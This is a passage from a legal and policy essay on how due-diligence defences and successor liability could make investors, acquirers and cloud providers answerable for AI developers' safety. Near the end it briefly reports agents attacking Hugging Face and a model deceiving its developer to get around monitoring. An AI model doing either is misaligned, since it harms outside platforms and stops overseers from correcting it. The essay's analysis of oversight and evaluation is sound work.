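On December 24, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a similar deal with Groq, a smaller designer of chips for running AI models. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, put the price at $20 billion for a non-exclusive license and many key employees, including the chief executive. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. The companies did not file the deal for competition review, and Groq remained formally independent, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

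The chairman of the US FTC, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review, according to LexisNexis' *US FTC to scrutinise Big Tech’s talent acquisition deals*. Reuters reported in September that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system promoting innovation. The Next Web notes that such deals are hard for the government to challenge because antitrust law generally depends on a change of control, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. Britain's competition authority took a broader view in 2024, when it decided that it could review as a merger Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer,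 together with a license of Inflection's technology. It then cleared the deal.

These investigations concern competition. Three senators called such deals "de facto" mergers in a letter announced in *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), but the phrase has a different meaning in successor liability. A court hearing an injury claim considers whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer, whether the seller dissolved and who continued its business, rather than whether the deal reduced competition. A regulator's finding that Nvidia had effectively acquired Groq would therefore not make Nvidia liable for Groq's debts. Still, the investigation might uncover messages showing that both companies expected Groq to wither, and customers injured by an AI developer's product could use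 similar evidence to sue the buyer after such a deal.

### Report it within six months

Successor liability could discourage a careful company from buying a badly run one, even if the buyer would stop the wrongdoing. The Justice Department has tried to solve this problem for criminal liability. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Safe Harbor Policy* (2023) describes a presumption that prosecutors will decline to charge buyers that report crimes they discover at the companies they acquire.

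To qualify, a buyer must report the misconduct within six months of closing, whether the buyer discovered it before or after the deal. It must also cooperate with the investigation, fix the problem within a year of closing, compensate victims and give up the profits. Prosecutors can extend both deadlines if the circumstances justify it. But a buyer that finds a threat to national security, or ongoing or imminent harm, cannot wait for the deadline to report it.

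The policy covers only genuine deals between independent parties. It excludes misconduct that was already public or known to the department, or that someone was already required to disclose. Serious wrongdoing at the acquired company does not disqualify the buyer, although it may prevent the acquired company from escaping prosecution. Debevoise (2023), a law firm, says the protection can also cover the buyer's own liability if the misconduct continues after closing but within the six months. Monaco warned that a buyer that does not investigate effectively or report what it finds will face "full successor liability."

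The first company to benefit was White Deer, a private equity firm in Texas, according to Proskauer. It had bought Unicat, which violated US sanctions by making 23 sales of chemical catalysts for oil refining between 2014 and 2021. White Deer discovered the violations and reported them. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute White Deer. Its *Department of Justice declines prosecution of private equity firm that self-disclosed sanctions* credits White Deer's disclosure with stopping ongoing violations and helping to convict Unicat's former chief executive. DLA Piper's *Private equity acquirer avoids “Unicat-astrophe” following voluntary disclosures to the DOJ* (2025) explains that Unicat itself received a non-prosecution agreement, a less favorable outcome.

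In March 2026, the Justice Department issued a single policy for nearly all corporate crime. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), it replaced the National Security Division's policy, under which White Deer had avoided prosecution. But Mayer Brown's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy For All Criminal Matters* (2026) says the safe harbor for acquisitions continues and that the new policy refers to it. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the status of the National Security Division's policy as unresolved. A buyer can probably still use the safe harbor, but should confirm which version applies before relying on it.

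### Could the same bargain work for unsafe models?

Suppose the buyer in the invented case finds the memo only after closing. The Justice Department's policy would help the buyer if the developer had committed a crime, such as defrauding customers about its tests. If the developer had merely tested too little, there might be no crime to prosecute, in which case the policy would not help. To help the buyer then, a legislature would have to create a penalty for unsafe development that could be waived, or offer relief from something else, such as punitive damages.

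The buyer would also need a suitable agency to report to. According to Paul, Weiss, a report made only to a regulator or a state government generally does not qualify for protection under the March 2026 policy. That makes sense if the aim is to catch criminals, but prosecutors are poorly placed to judge whether a model's failed tests make it dangerous. An AI version of the policy should accept reports to an agency whose engineers can examine the model. That agency would need the power to grant the protection or to bind whoever grants it.

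Six months is too long if the public is already using the model. A better rule, based on the existing exception for ongoing harm, would require the buyer to report a serious danger within days of finding it and to restrict the model while investigating. The six-month deadline could still apply to poor records or incomplete tests that have not revealed a danger. Fixing the problem might mean retraining the model, repeating the tests or withdrawing the model from sale. If the developer had let people download the model, the buyer could not recall every copy, so the rule could require only warnings and a repaired version.

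Injured users' claims are the hardest problem. The Justice Department's policy does not stop private lawsuits, and a report admitting that a model is unsafe would be strong evidence in one, so the buyer's lawyers might advise against reporting. A legislature could spare a buyer that reports promptly from fines and punitive damages for what the developer did before closing, while leaving it liable for compensation wherever successor liability already applies. Removing liability for compensation as well would encourage more reports, but the people hurt by the model would have to bear their own losses.

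Finally, the law would have to decide who counts as an innocent buyer. A cloud provider that had worked inside the developer for years might have known about the skipped tests long before it bought the company. Buying the company and reporting what it already knew should not erase its liability for having assisted the developer. In a license-and-hire deal, the licensee does not acquire the developer, so a rule written only for acquirers would give it no reason to report, even if it had hired the engineers who knew about the failures and left the developer with too few people to fix them.

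## How due diligence became a legal defense in other fields

The Justice Department's safe harbor rewards buyers for reporting what they find, while some other laws reward the investigation itself. Under these laws, a party is liable unless it proves that it investigated reasonably, which is called a due-diligence defense. An investor that never asked about safety could not use this defense. American securities law has worked this way since 1933, and in November 2026 it began to apply to the banks that sold shares in a leading AI developer.

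### Section 11 of the Securities Act

A company that offers securities to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Banks called underwriters then sell the securities. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission. They can sue the company, its directors, anyone else who signed the statement, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors who vouched for part of it. Investors do not have to prove that any of these defendants knew about the falsehood or omission.

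The company has almost no defense, but the others can escape liability by proving that they were careful. If an auditor has certified figures in the document, an underwriter only has to show that it believed them and had no reasonable ground for doubt. For the rest of the document, it must prove that it made a reasonable investigation and then had good reason to believe its contents. The standard of care is that of a "prudent man in the management of his own property."

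### BarChris: asking questions is not enough

BarChris built bowling alleys during a boom in the sport. In May 1961 it sold bonds through eight investment banks led by Drexel, and by October 1962 it was bankrupt. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, McLean (1968) ruled that the banks had not investigated enough, although Drexel's partner and its lawyer had asked sensible questions at several long meetings. The table compares some of the answers BarChris's treasurer gave them with the facts.

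| Subject | The treasurer's answer | What the banks could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Liability if customers in leaseback deals defaulted | 25% of the amount owed | The financing agreements made it 100%. |
| Building alleys without a customer | BarChris did not do this. | Its executive committee had heard about twelve alleys, built or planned, that had no contracts. |
| Operating alleys itself | BarChris did not do this. | It was already running one and planned to run two more. |
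| Loans from its own officers | They had been repaid, and no more were planned. | The officers made new loans the next month. |

Drexel's lawyer sent a junior colleague to BarChris's office for one day. The colleague read the directors' minutes, but the only "major contract" he later remembered seeing was an insurance policy. The treasurer said that nobody had written up the executive committee's recent minutes because the meetings were routine. The lawyer did not insist on seeing them, though he knew from experience that such minutes can be extremely important.

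McLean reasoned that making underwriters liable would give investors no extra protection if the underwriters could simply believe the company's managers. Underwriters had to make "some reasonable attempt to verify" what the managers told them, and how much was enough would depend on the case. The seven other banks had relied on Drexel and checked nothing themselves, so they were liable too. McLean also held liable a director who had joined the board a month before the sale and signed a signature page without seeing the final document. The banks' defense succeeded only for the 1960 figures, which an accounting firm had audited.

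If an AI investor asks the developer whether it has fixed every failure found in testing, and accepts the answer "yes," the investor has done about as much as Drexel did. Under McLean's standard, the investor would also have to look at some of the test records.

The ruling changed practice. *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, reported that lawyers, accountants and underwriters were making more thorough examinations, which raised the cost of financing.

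### WorldCom: when an audit is not enough

WorldCom, a telephone company, sold bonds to the public in May 2000 and May 2001. By early 2001 its executives were disguising everyday network costs as long-term investments, which made the company look more profitable. After the fraud was exposed in 2002, WorldCom went bankrupt and its investors sued the banks that had underwritten the bonds. The banks replied that the executives had fooled everyone, including the auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had approved the annual accounts and had sent the banks "comfort letters" stating that it had seen nothing in the unaudited quarterly figures that needed major correction.

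Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, refused to accept the audits and letters as a complete defense. Underwriters can normally rely on audited accounts, but not if they have seen a red flag. The investors' best example was that WorldCom spent a significantly smaller share of its revenue on network costs than its two closest competitors did. Anyone could have calculated this from public documents, and no analyst had said it suggested fraud, but Cote still thought a jury could find that a prudent bank would have asked about it.

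Cote did not treat a motive for fraud as a red flag by itself. The banks knew that WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed so heavily against his shares that a fall in their price could have ruined him. This gave him a motive to inflate the price, but the banks had no evidence that he was dishonest. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's urgent need for revenue would not be a red flag about its test results. It might be a red flag if the developer's model failed far fewer tests than competitors' similar models.

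No auditor had given a full opinion on the quarterly figures, so the banks had to prove that they had investigated those figures themselves. The only written record of their work on the 2000 sale was a memo by their lawyers covering nine days in May. It described one telephone call with WorldCom's finance chief and listed the documents the lawyers had reviewed. Cote ruled that comfort letters were important evidence but could not establish the defense on their own.

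She also addressed the argument that the banks would not have found the fraud even if they had looked. A bank that investigates reasonably is not liable if the company hides the truth too well, but a bank that fails to investigate can't defend itself by saying it would have found nothing, because nobody can know what it would have found. A bank that finds a red flag it cannot resolve must insist on disclosure, withdraw from the sale, or accept the risk of liability.

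Cote left it to a jury to decide whether the banks' work had been reasonable, but the banks settled before a jury could rule. Citigroup alone paid $2.575 billion, and investors recovered more than $6.15 billion from all the defendants, according to BLB&G's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers. A weak record of due diligence can therefore cost a bank billions of dollars, though the settlements don't show how a jury would have ruled.

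Several scholars whom Cote quoted doubt that underwriters can still do this job. Drexel had months to study BarChris, whereas a large company can now register its securities in advance and sell them within hours through whichever bank offers the best terms. A bank that asks for more time may lose the business. The SEC has answered that a bank can study likely clients continuously, and that nobody can force it to go ahead before it has finished. Investors competing for a place in an AI developer's funding round face similar pressure. Section 11 reduces the pressure on underwriters somewhat because it applies to all of them, so a bank that wins a client by offering to skip the work also takes on the risk of liability.

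### An AI developer's prospectus

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, according to the company's pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the sale was the largest initial public offering on record. By the time it closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion, based on figures from Anthropic (2026). Section 11 now applies to the underwriters, who include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

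Suppose the hypothetical developer that cut its tests from eight weeks to two also sells shares to the public, and its prospectus states that it completes eight weeks of tests before every release. If the share price falls when investors learn about the shorter tests, shareholders could sue the banks that underwrote the offering without proving that the banks knew about them. The banks would have to show how they checked the statement. They could rely on an outside expert, as they can with audited accounts, only if the expert had formally certified the test results for the prospectus.

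But section 11 is about false statements, so a developer that fully discloses a danger gives its shareholders little to sue over, even if it does nothing to reduce the danger. Anthropic's filing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus addressed to the public.

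Section 11 also protects only people who bought the securities, so a user injured by the model could not sue under it. It generally does not make cloud providers or ordinary shareholders liable, although a fund's partner who sits on the developer's board when it files the registration statement can be personally liable.

### Contaminated land: the buyer's defense

Environmental law is a closer comparison, because the victims of pollution are usually not parties to the deal. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 to pay for cleaning up toxic waste. It makes the current owner of a contaminated site liable even if somebody else polluted it, and a single owner may have to pay for the whole cleanup.

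In 1986 Congress added a defense for buyers who had no reason to know of the contamination. It required a buyer to have made "all appropriate inquiries" into the site's earlier owners and uses. The statute did not set out a procedure, so buyers could not be sure what a court would expect. In 1993 ASTM, a private standards organization, published one, which became known as a Phase I environmental site assessment. A consultant searches government records and old maps, studies aerial photographs, interviews owners and occupants, and walks the site. If the consultant finds signs of contamination, the buyer can pay for a Phase II assessment, in which technicians test the soil and groundwater.

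The original defense had a serious flaw because a buyer that looked carefully and found pollution could no longer claim ignorance, and so would lose its protection if it bought the property anyway. In 2002 Congress therefore protected buyers that knew about contamination, as long as they made the required inquiries before buying and afterwards took reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks and prevent human exposure. Congress also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to define those inquiries by regulation.

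The EPA's rule took effect in 2006 and accepts the ASTM procedure. It sets minimum qualifications for the professional in charge, such as an engineer's or geologist's license and three years of relevant experience. Several parts of the assessment expire after 180 days. The professional works for the buyer and lacks the independence an auditor should have, but buyers usually want an accurate report because they will own any contamination in the ground. An underwriter has less reason to want problems found, since it earns most of its fee only if the sale goes ahead.

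A good assessment does not protect a buyer that ignores the result. In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), a property company bought parts of an old fertilizer site in South Carolina after commissioning assessments. It then failed to clean out and fill sumps, underground pits that can hold contaminated liquid. A federal appeals court held that the company had not taken appropriate care, so the company had to share the cost of the cleanup.

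An AI law could copy the 2002 bargain. A buyer that found a memo about failed tests would stay protected if it restricted the model and repaired the faults, but not if it ignored the memo. If the law protected only buyers who had found nothing, their lawyers would again have a reason not to read the test results.

### The lender's side: Fleet Factors

Superfund has always had a separate exemption for lenders. A bank that holds a mortgage or similar security does not count as an owner unless it participates in managing the site. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court read this exemption narrowly.

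Fleet had lent money to a cloth printing company in Georgia and taken its factory and equipment as security. The company failed, and Fleet hired a firm to auction off some of the equipment. Government inspectors later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large amount of asbestos at the site. The court said a lender could be liable if it was involved deeply enough that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose," even if it had never made such a decision. The judges expected this to encourage lenders to investigate how borrowers handled their waste.

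Lenders also saw that they could reduce the risk by staying out of borrowers' environmental decisions or refusing to lend to risky industries. Another appeals court decided that year that a lender's unused power to influence a borrower was not enough to make it liable. The EPA tried to settle the question with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later. In 1996 Congress rejected the broad reading in *Fleet Factors*. A lender now participates in management only if it actually takes control of environmental compliance or of the site's day-to-day operations. It can inspect the site, demand a cleanup and enforce the terms of the loan without losing its protection.

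The 1996 law's list of permitted oversight is the part most useful to an AI developer's investors. An investor might hesitate to demand more safety tests if the demand could later be used as evidence that it controlled the developer. A statute could specify that reading test results, requiring repairs and refusing to fund a release do not count as control, but that ordering staff to shorten the tests does.

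But Congress did not require lenders to investigate in return for the exemption, so a bank that never asks about waste has the same protection as one that inspects every year. Many banks still want a Phase I environmental assessment, because contamination can destroy the value of the land that secures the loan. An AI investor has a weaker financial reason to look for danger, because a model that harms outsiders may still be profitable.

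### What happened when parent companies gained protection

The best evidence that this kind of liability changes behavior comes from parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable under Superfund; the parent must have run the polluting operations itself, unless a court can pierce the corporate veil. Some appeals courts had previously been harder on parents, so the ruling increased parents' protection more in those courts' regions.

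Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). They compared pollution from subsidiaries' plants before and after the ruling, in places where parents gained protection and places where the law had changed less. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The increase seemed to come from lower investment in pollution-reducing equipment and processes rather than from higher production.

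Cutting a test program similarly lowers the company's costs and moves the risk to other people. The study therefore supports making an AI developer's owner responsible for what the developer does. It is weaker evidence about minority investors and cloud providers, who often cannot order a developer to spend more on safety. It also measured the effect of narrowing liability and did not test whether a defense for careful parent companies would have reduced pollution.

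### Failure to prevent fraud in Britain

Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applies the idea of a due-diligence defense to crime. Under an offense in force since September 1, 2025, a large organization is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets.

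Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director or manager knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. If convicted, it can face an unlimited fine.

The government's guidance recommends assessing the risks, doing due diligence on associated persons, training staff and reviewing whether the procedures work. It does not require an outside assessor, and following it does not guarantee a defense. An organization will learn whether its procedures were reasonable only if a case reaches court, and the outcome can be uncertain. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, under an earlier British offense of failing to prevent bribery, although the company had reported the bribery itself and argued that a business of its size did not need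 elaborate controls.

For AI, the offense matters most to acquirers. If a subsidiary lies to British customers about its safety tests to benefit its parent, a large parent company could be guilty even if it did not know about the lie. A cloud provider could be guilty if its own sales staff knowingly repeated the developer's false claims to win business. But a developer is not normally an associated person of its investors, because it sells its model on its own behalf. The offense also does not apply if the developer tests too little but deceives no one, because that is not fraud.

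### The EU directive and the missing financiers

The European Union's directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains, and then try to prevent or end it. A voluntary policy would not legally require them to act on what they find.

Amendments completed in 2026 narrowed the directive before it applied to any company. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. These companies must comply from July 2029. The amendments also limited fines to 3% of worldwide turnover and removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue, leaving such claims to national law.

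The directive hardly covers lending and investing. A large bank must examine its suppliers, but not the businesses it lends to or invests in. Cloud providers also have few duties under it toward the developers they host, because its rules on the later stages of a supply chain concern the distribution, transport and storage of products. A technology company that builds a developer's model into its own service is more exposed, since the developer is then its supplier. An acquirer would have to examine the developer as a subsidiary. Even then, a faulty model would matter only if it threatened one of the rights or environmental interests the directive lists.

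### How close AI development comes

A due-diligence defense is most useful to a partner that can tell in advance how much investigation is enough. Land buyers can, because they have a published procedure and a legal list of hazardous substances. AI developers have no comparable list of required tests or passing scores, so a partner would be closer to Drexel's position in 1961, when no court had yet decided how much an underwriter had to do.

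That gap matters less for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran the eight weeks of tests it advertised, because partners should be able to answer them from its records. A legislature could therefore start with a defense for partners that verify a developer's safety claims, much as underwriters verify a prospectus. It could add a standard for the tests themselves once one exists.

Outside specialists already evaluate some advanced models, which partly meets the need for independent assessors. But the developer often decides what these specialists may examine and publish, and they have no professional license to lose. Licensing them would not be enough, since WorldCom's auditor was one of the largest accounting firms in the world. Partners would still have to follow up on red flags that an evaluator had missed.

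AI development is furthest behind other fields on the duty to act. Several developers have promised in their safety policies to delay or restrict a model that proves too dangerous, but they write these policies themselves and can revise them. An investor or cloud provider that receives an evaluation showing a model is dangerous usually has no legal duty to act on it. If a law accepted the evaluation alone as a defense, an investor or provider could commission one, read that the model was dangerous, and support the release anyway.

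## What a safety investigation of an AI developer would contain

A useful safety investigation would continue after the deal, under contract terms that let the partner act on problems it discovers and leave if the developer won't fix them. Developers have begun to publish some of the records needed for such an investigation, partly because three American states have passed laws requiring them.

### Before the deal

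Suppose an investor is considering a new funding round for the hypothetical developer that planned eight weeks of tests and stopped after two. The investor could examine five kinds of records before signing.

| Record | What to check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for, what result would delay a release, and whether it has weakened these rules | Anyone; a lawyer can compare old and new versions |
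| Evaluation results | Whether the tests ran as planned, and which failures remain in the model on sale | An outside evaluator with the raw test logs |
| Incident record | What went wrong, how soon the developer noticed, and what it changed | The investor's engineers, using public reports and the developer's own list |
| Security | Whether an outsider or employee could steal or alter the model | A specialist security firm |
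| Staff complaints | How many safety complaints staff made, and how managers answered them | An employment lawyer who sees no names |

The investigation should start with the framework, which is free to read and contains promises that the investor can compare with the other records. If the developer promised eight weeks of testing, the investor can check the dates in the test logs. Relying on a summary written for investors instead would be a mistake, because the developer chooses what goes into it. Drexel made a similar mistake when it accepted the answers of BarChris's treasurer. The investor needs to be more careful with the complaints, because a developer could use an investor's questions to identify a whistleblower.

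### What three state laws put on record

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

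A large developer's private test schedule can become a legal duty when the developer writes it into its public framework. If the framework says that every model is tested for eight weeks, and the developer stops after two, it has probably broken the law. An investor whose board papers showed the shorter schedule could not say that the promise was hard to find, because it would only have to compare those papers with a public web page. That might satisfy a "should have known" rule, but not a rule that requires actual knowledge.

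SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover some incidents that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

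Partners can't read the California reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information about them. An investor has to ask the developer for copies. The developer may refuse, but if it had to file the reports, it can hardly claim that they don't exist.

The New York law may also help regulators find the investors. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating an advanced model in the state, and a privately held developer must include information about its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A regulator investigating an accident would then have a list of people to question about what they knew.

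Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must examine whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer ran the eight weeks of tests it had promised without deciding whether eight weeks was enough. The law also has rules on accessing, keeping and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Auditors must first be trained, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build that expertise.

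All three laws concern extreme events. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime carried out autonomously by an AI system, or a loss of control over one. A chatbot that harms one vulnerable user, as Megan Garcia alleged, falls outside this definition. The laws also exclude many smaller developers. Injured people generally can't sue under these laws either. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits, while California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but doesn't expressly bar private suits. The documents these laws require are therefore more useful as evidence in an ordinary tort claim.

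SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investor that reads such a description knows that a fuller document exists. If the investor's contract entitles it to that document and it deliberately avoids asking for it, it begins to resemble the fund that told its advisers not to open the folder.

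### Published incidents

OpenAI has published accounts of its agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most from May or June. In the best-known case, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

An investor that put new money into OpenAI after these disclosures would struggle to argue that it had no reason to ask how the company controls its agents. But the disclosures would not prove that the investor knew of a fault in the next model. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Smith & Wesson*, where the manufacturers knew that some dealers broke the law but not which ones. A published incident is best treated as a reason to ask whether the developer found the cause and whether the new model shares it. The dates also matter, because a partner that relied only on what OpenAI published could have learned of an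 incident months late.

Incidents inside a developer deserve as much attention as those after a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An investor that asks only for the final test results would miss both kinds of problem. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from this argument, but the attack supports it.

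### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators can read material that an investor's advisers would rarely see, but their agreements limit what they may share.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so METR is to read the evidence and publish its conclusions. Sizov (2026), reporting on the agreement for a Ukrainian news site, writes that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions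 in narrow categories such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much can still stay hidden. It examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the categories it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to hand over the full report. In a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, defends the redactions as protecting information that could speed up other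 developers, but accepts that they make METR's work hard to verify.

Even so, a published conclusion can be useful without the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An investor who read only the company's report would not have known that informed outsiders disagreed with it. Now that METR has published its view, a careful investor would ask Anthropic how it responded.

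OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. On November 16 the company named four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six working there for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A safety researcher told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

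Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it hears in conversation. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI must formally confirm what an employee said before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers stopped a test early and OpenAI declines to confirm this, the public may never learn the details. Apollo can still disclose the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, which gives a partner that reads the disclosure a specific reason to question OpenAI.

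Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

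The committee's members will find it hard to claim they didn't know about findings left out of the public version. An investor or cloud provider could ask for the committee's copy and promise to keep it confidential. Without that copy, it would know only what Transluce was free to publish, and a claimant would have trouble proving that it knew more.

### What to put in the contract

An investor has the most power to obtain information before it signs, but an investor using the standard venture template has to negotiate any safety terms itself.

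The simplest contractual protection is a warranty, a factual promise that gives the investor a remedy if it proves false. It should be specific enough for an evaluator to check, such as "The developer completed the tests described in its framework and has disclosed every unresolved serious failure." "The model is safe" is too vague to be much use. The contract should also require prompt notice of incidents. New York's 72-hour limit would be convenient to borrow, but the contract should define incidents more broadly, to include injuries to individual users as well as catastrophes.

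The investor can also release its money in stages. If it commits $500 million, it might pay $350 million at signing for research and training, and the remaining $150 million only after a named evaluator confirms that the eight weeks of tests took place and that no serious failure remains. A cloud provider could similarly supply the computing capacity for training first and the extra capacity for a public launch after the tests. Google's funding for Anthropic already allows conditions of this kind, though they concern revenue.

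Staged payment also makes it easier to prove what an investor knew. If the evaluator reports that the tests stopped after two weeks and the investor waives the condition, the waiver shows that the investor knew about the short tests and chose to pay.

Finally, the confidentiality clause should allow the investor to report dangers to the authorities. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from members of the public, so an investor could file one.

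### Reviewing new models

A warranty about one model becomes outdated when the developer trains another, so the contract should name the people who will review each new model for the partner and specify when the developer must tell them about it. The reviewers need enough expertise to understand a test report, and their bonuses should not depend on the launch. They should also see models that the developer uses only internally, given Apollo's point about early development.

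Some events should oblige the reviewers to pass the matter upward:

- the developer shortens or drops a planned test;
- it weakens its published framework;
- an outside evaluator reports that the company refused important access or removed key evidence;
- a serious incident occurs, or the developer reports one late;
- several safety staff resign or complain about the same model.

None of these proves that the model is unsafe. A developer might drop a test because a better one has replaced it, and the reviewers could record that explanation and close the matter. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, they should take the matter to senior managers at both companies within a fixed number of days. Transluce's agreement similarly lets it take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

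Escalation prevents a common problem in companies, where an engineer sees that the tests were stopped but the colleague who approves the advertisement doesn't know. It also means that senior people at the partner company will know about the stopped tests and have to decide what to do.

### How a partner can leave

An investor can refuse to make the next payment if the contract allows it. Getting its money back is harder because shares in a private company may have few buyers. Selling them to a less careful investor also would not make the model safer. The investor could negotiate a right to sell its shares back to the developer if the developer lied about its tests, but a developer in trouble may be unable to pay.

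A cloud provider can stop supplying computers, but a sudden shutdown may hurt people who rely on the model. The contract could let the provider refuse new training jobs immediately while keeping existing services running for a limited time. If the model itself is the danger, the provider would need the power to suspend it at once.

A partner that leaves stops helping the developer but keeps any liability for help it already gave. The date it decided to leave shows how quickly it acted on what it knew.

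### What the existing guides ask

The most authoritative guide is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It asks companies to take six steps: adopt policies for responsible conduct, identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report what they have done, and help remedy harm where appropriate. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance addresses investors and cloud providers directly, as suppliers of what AI developers need.

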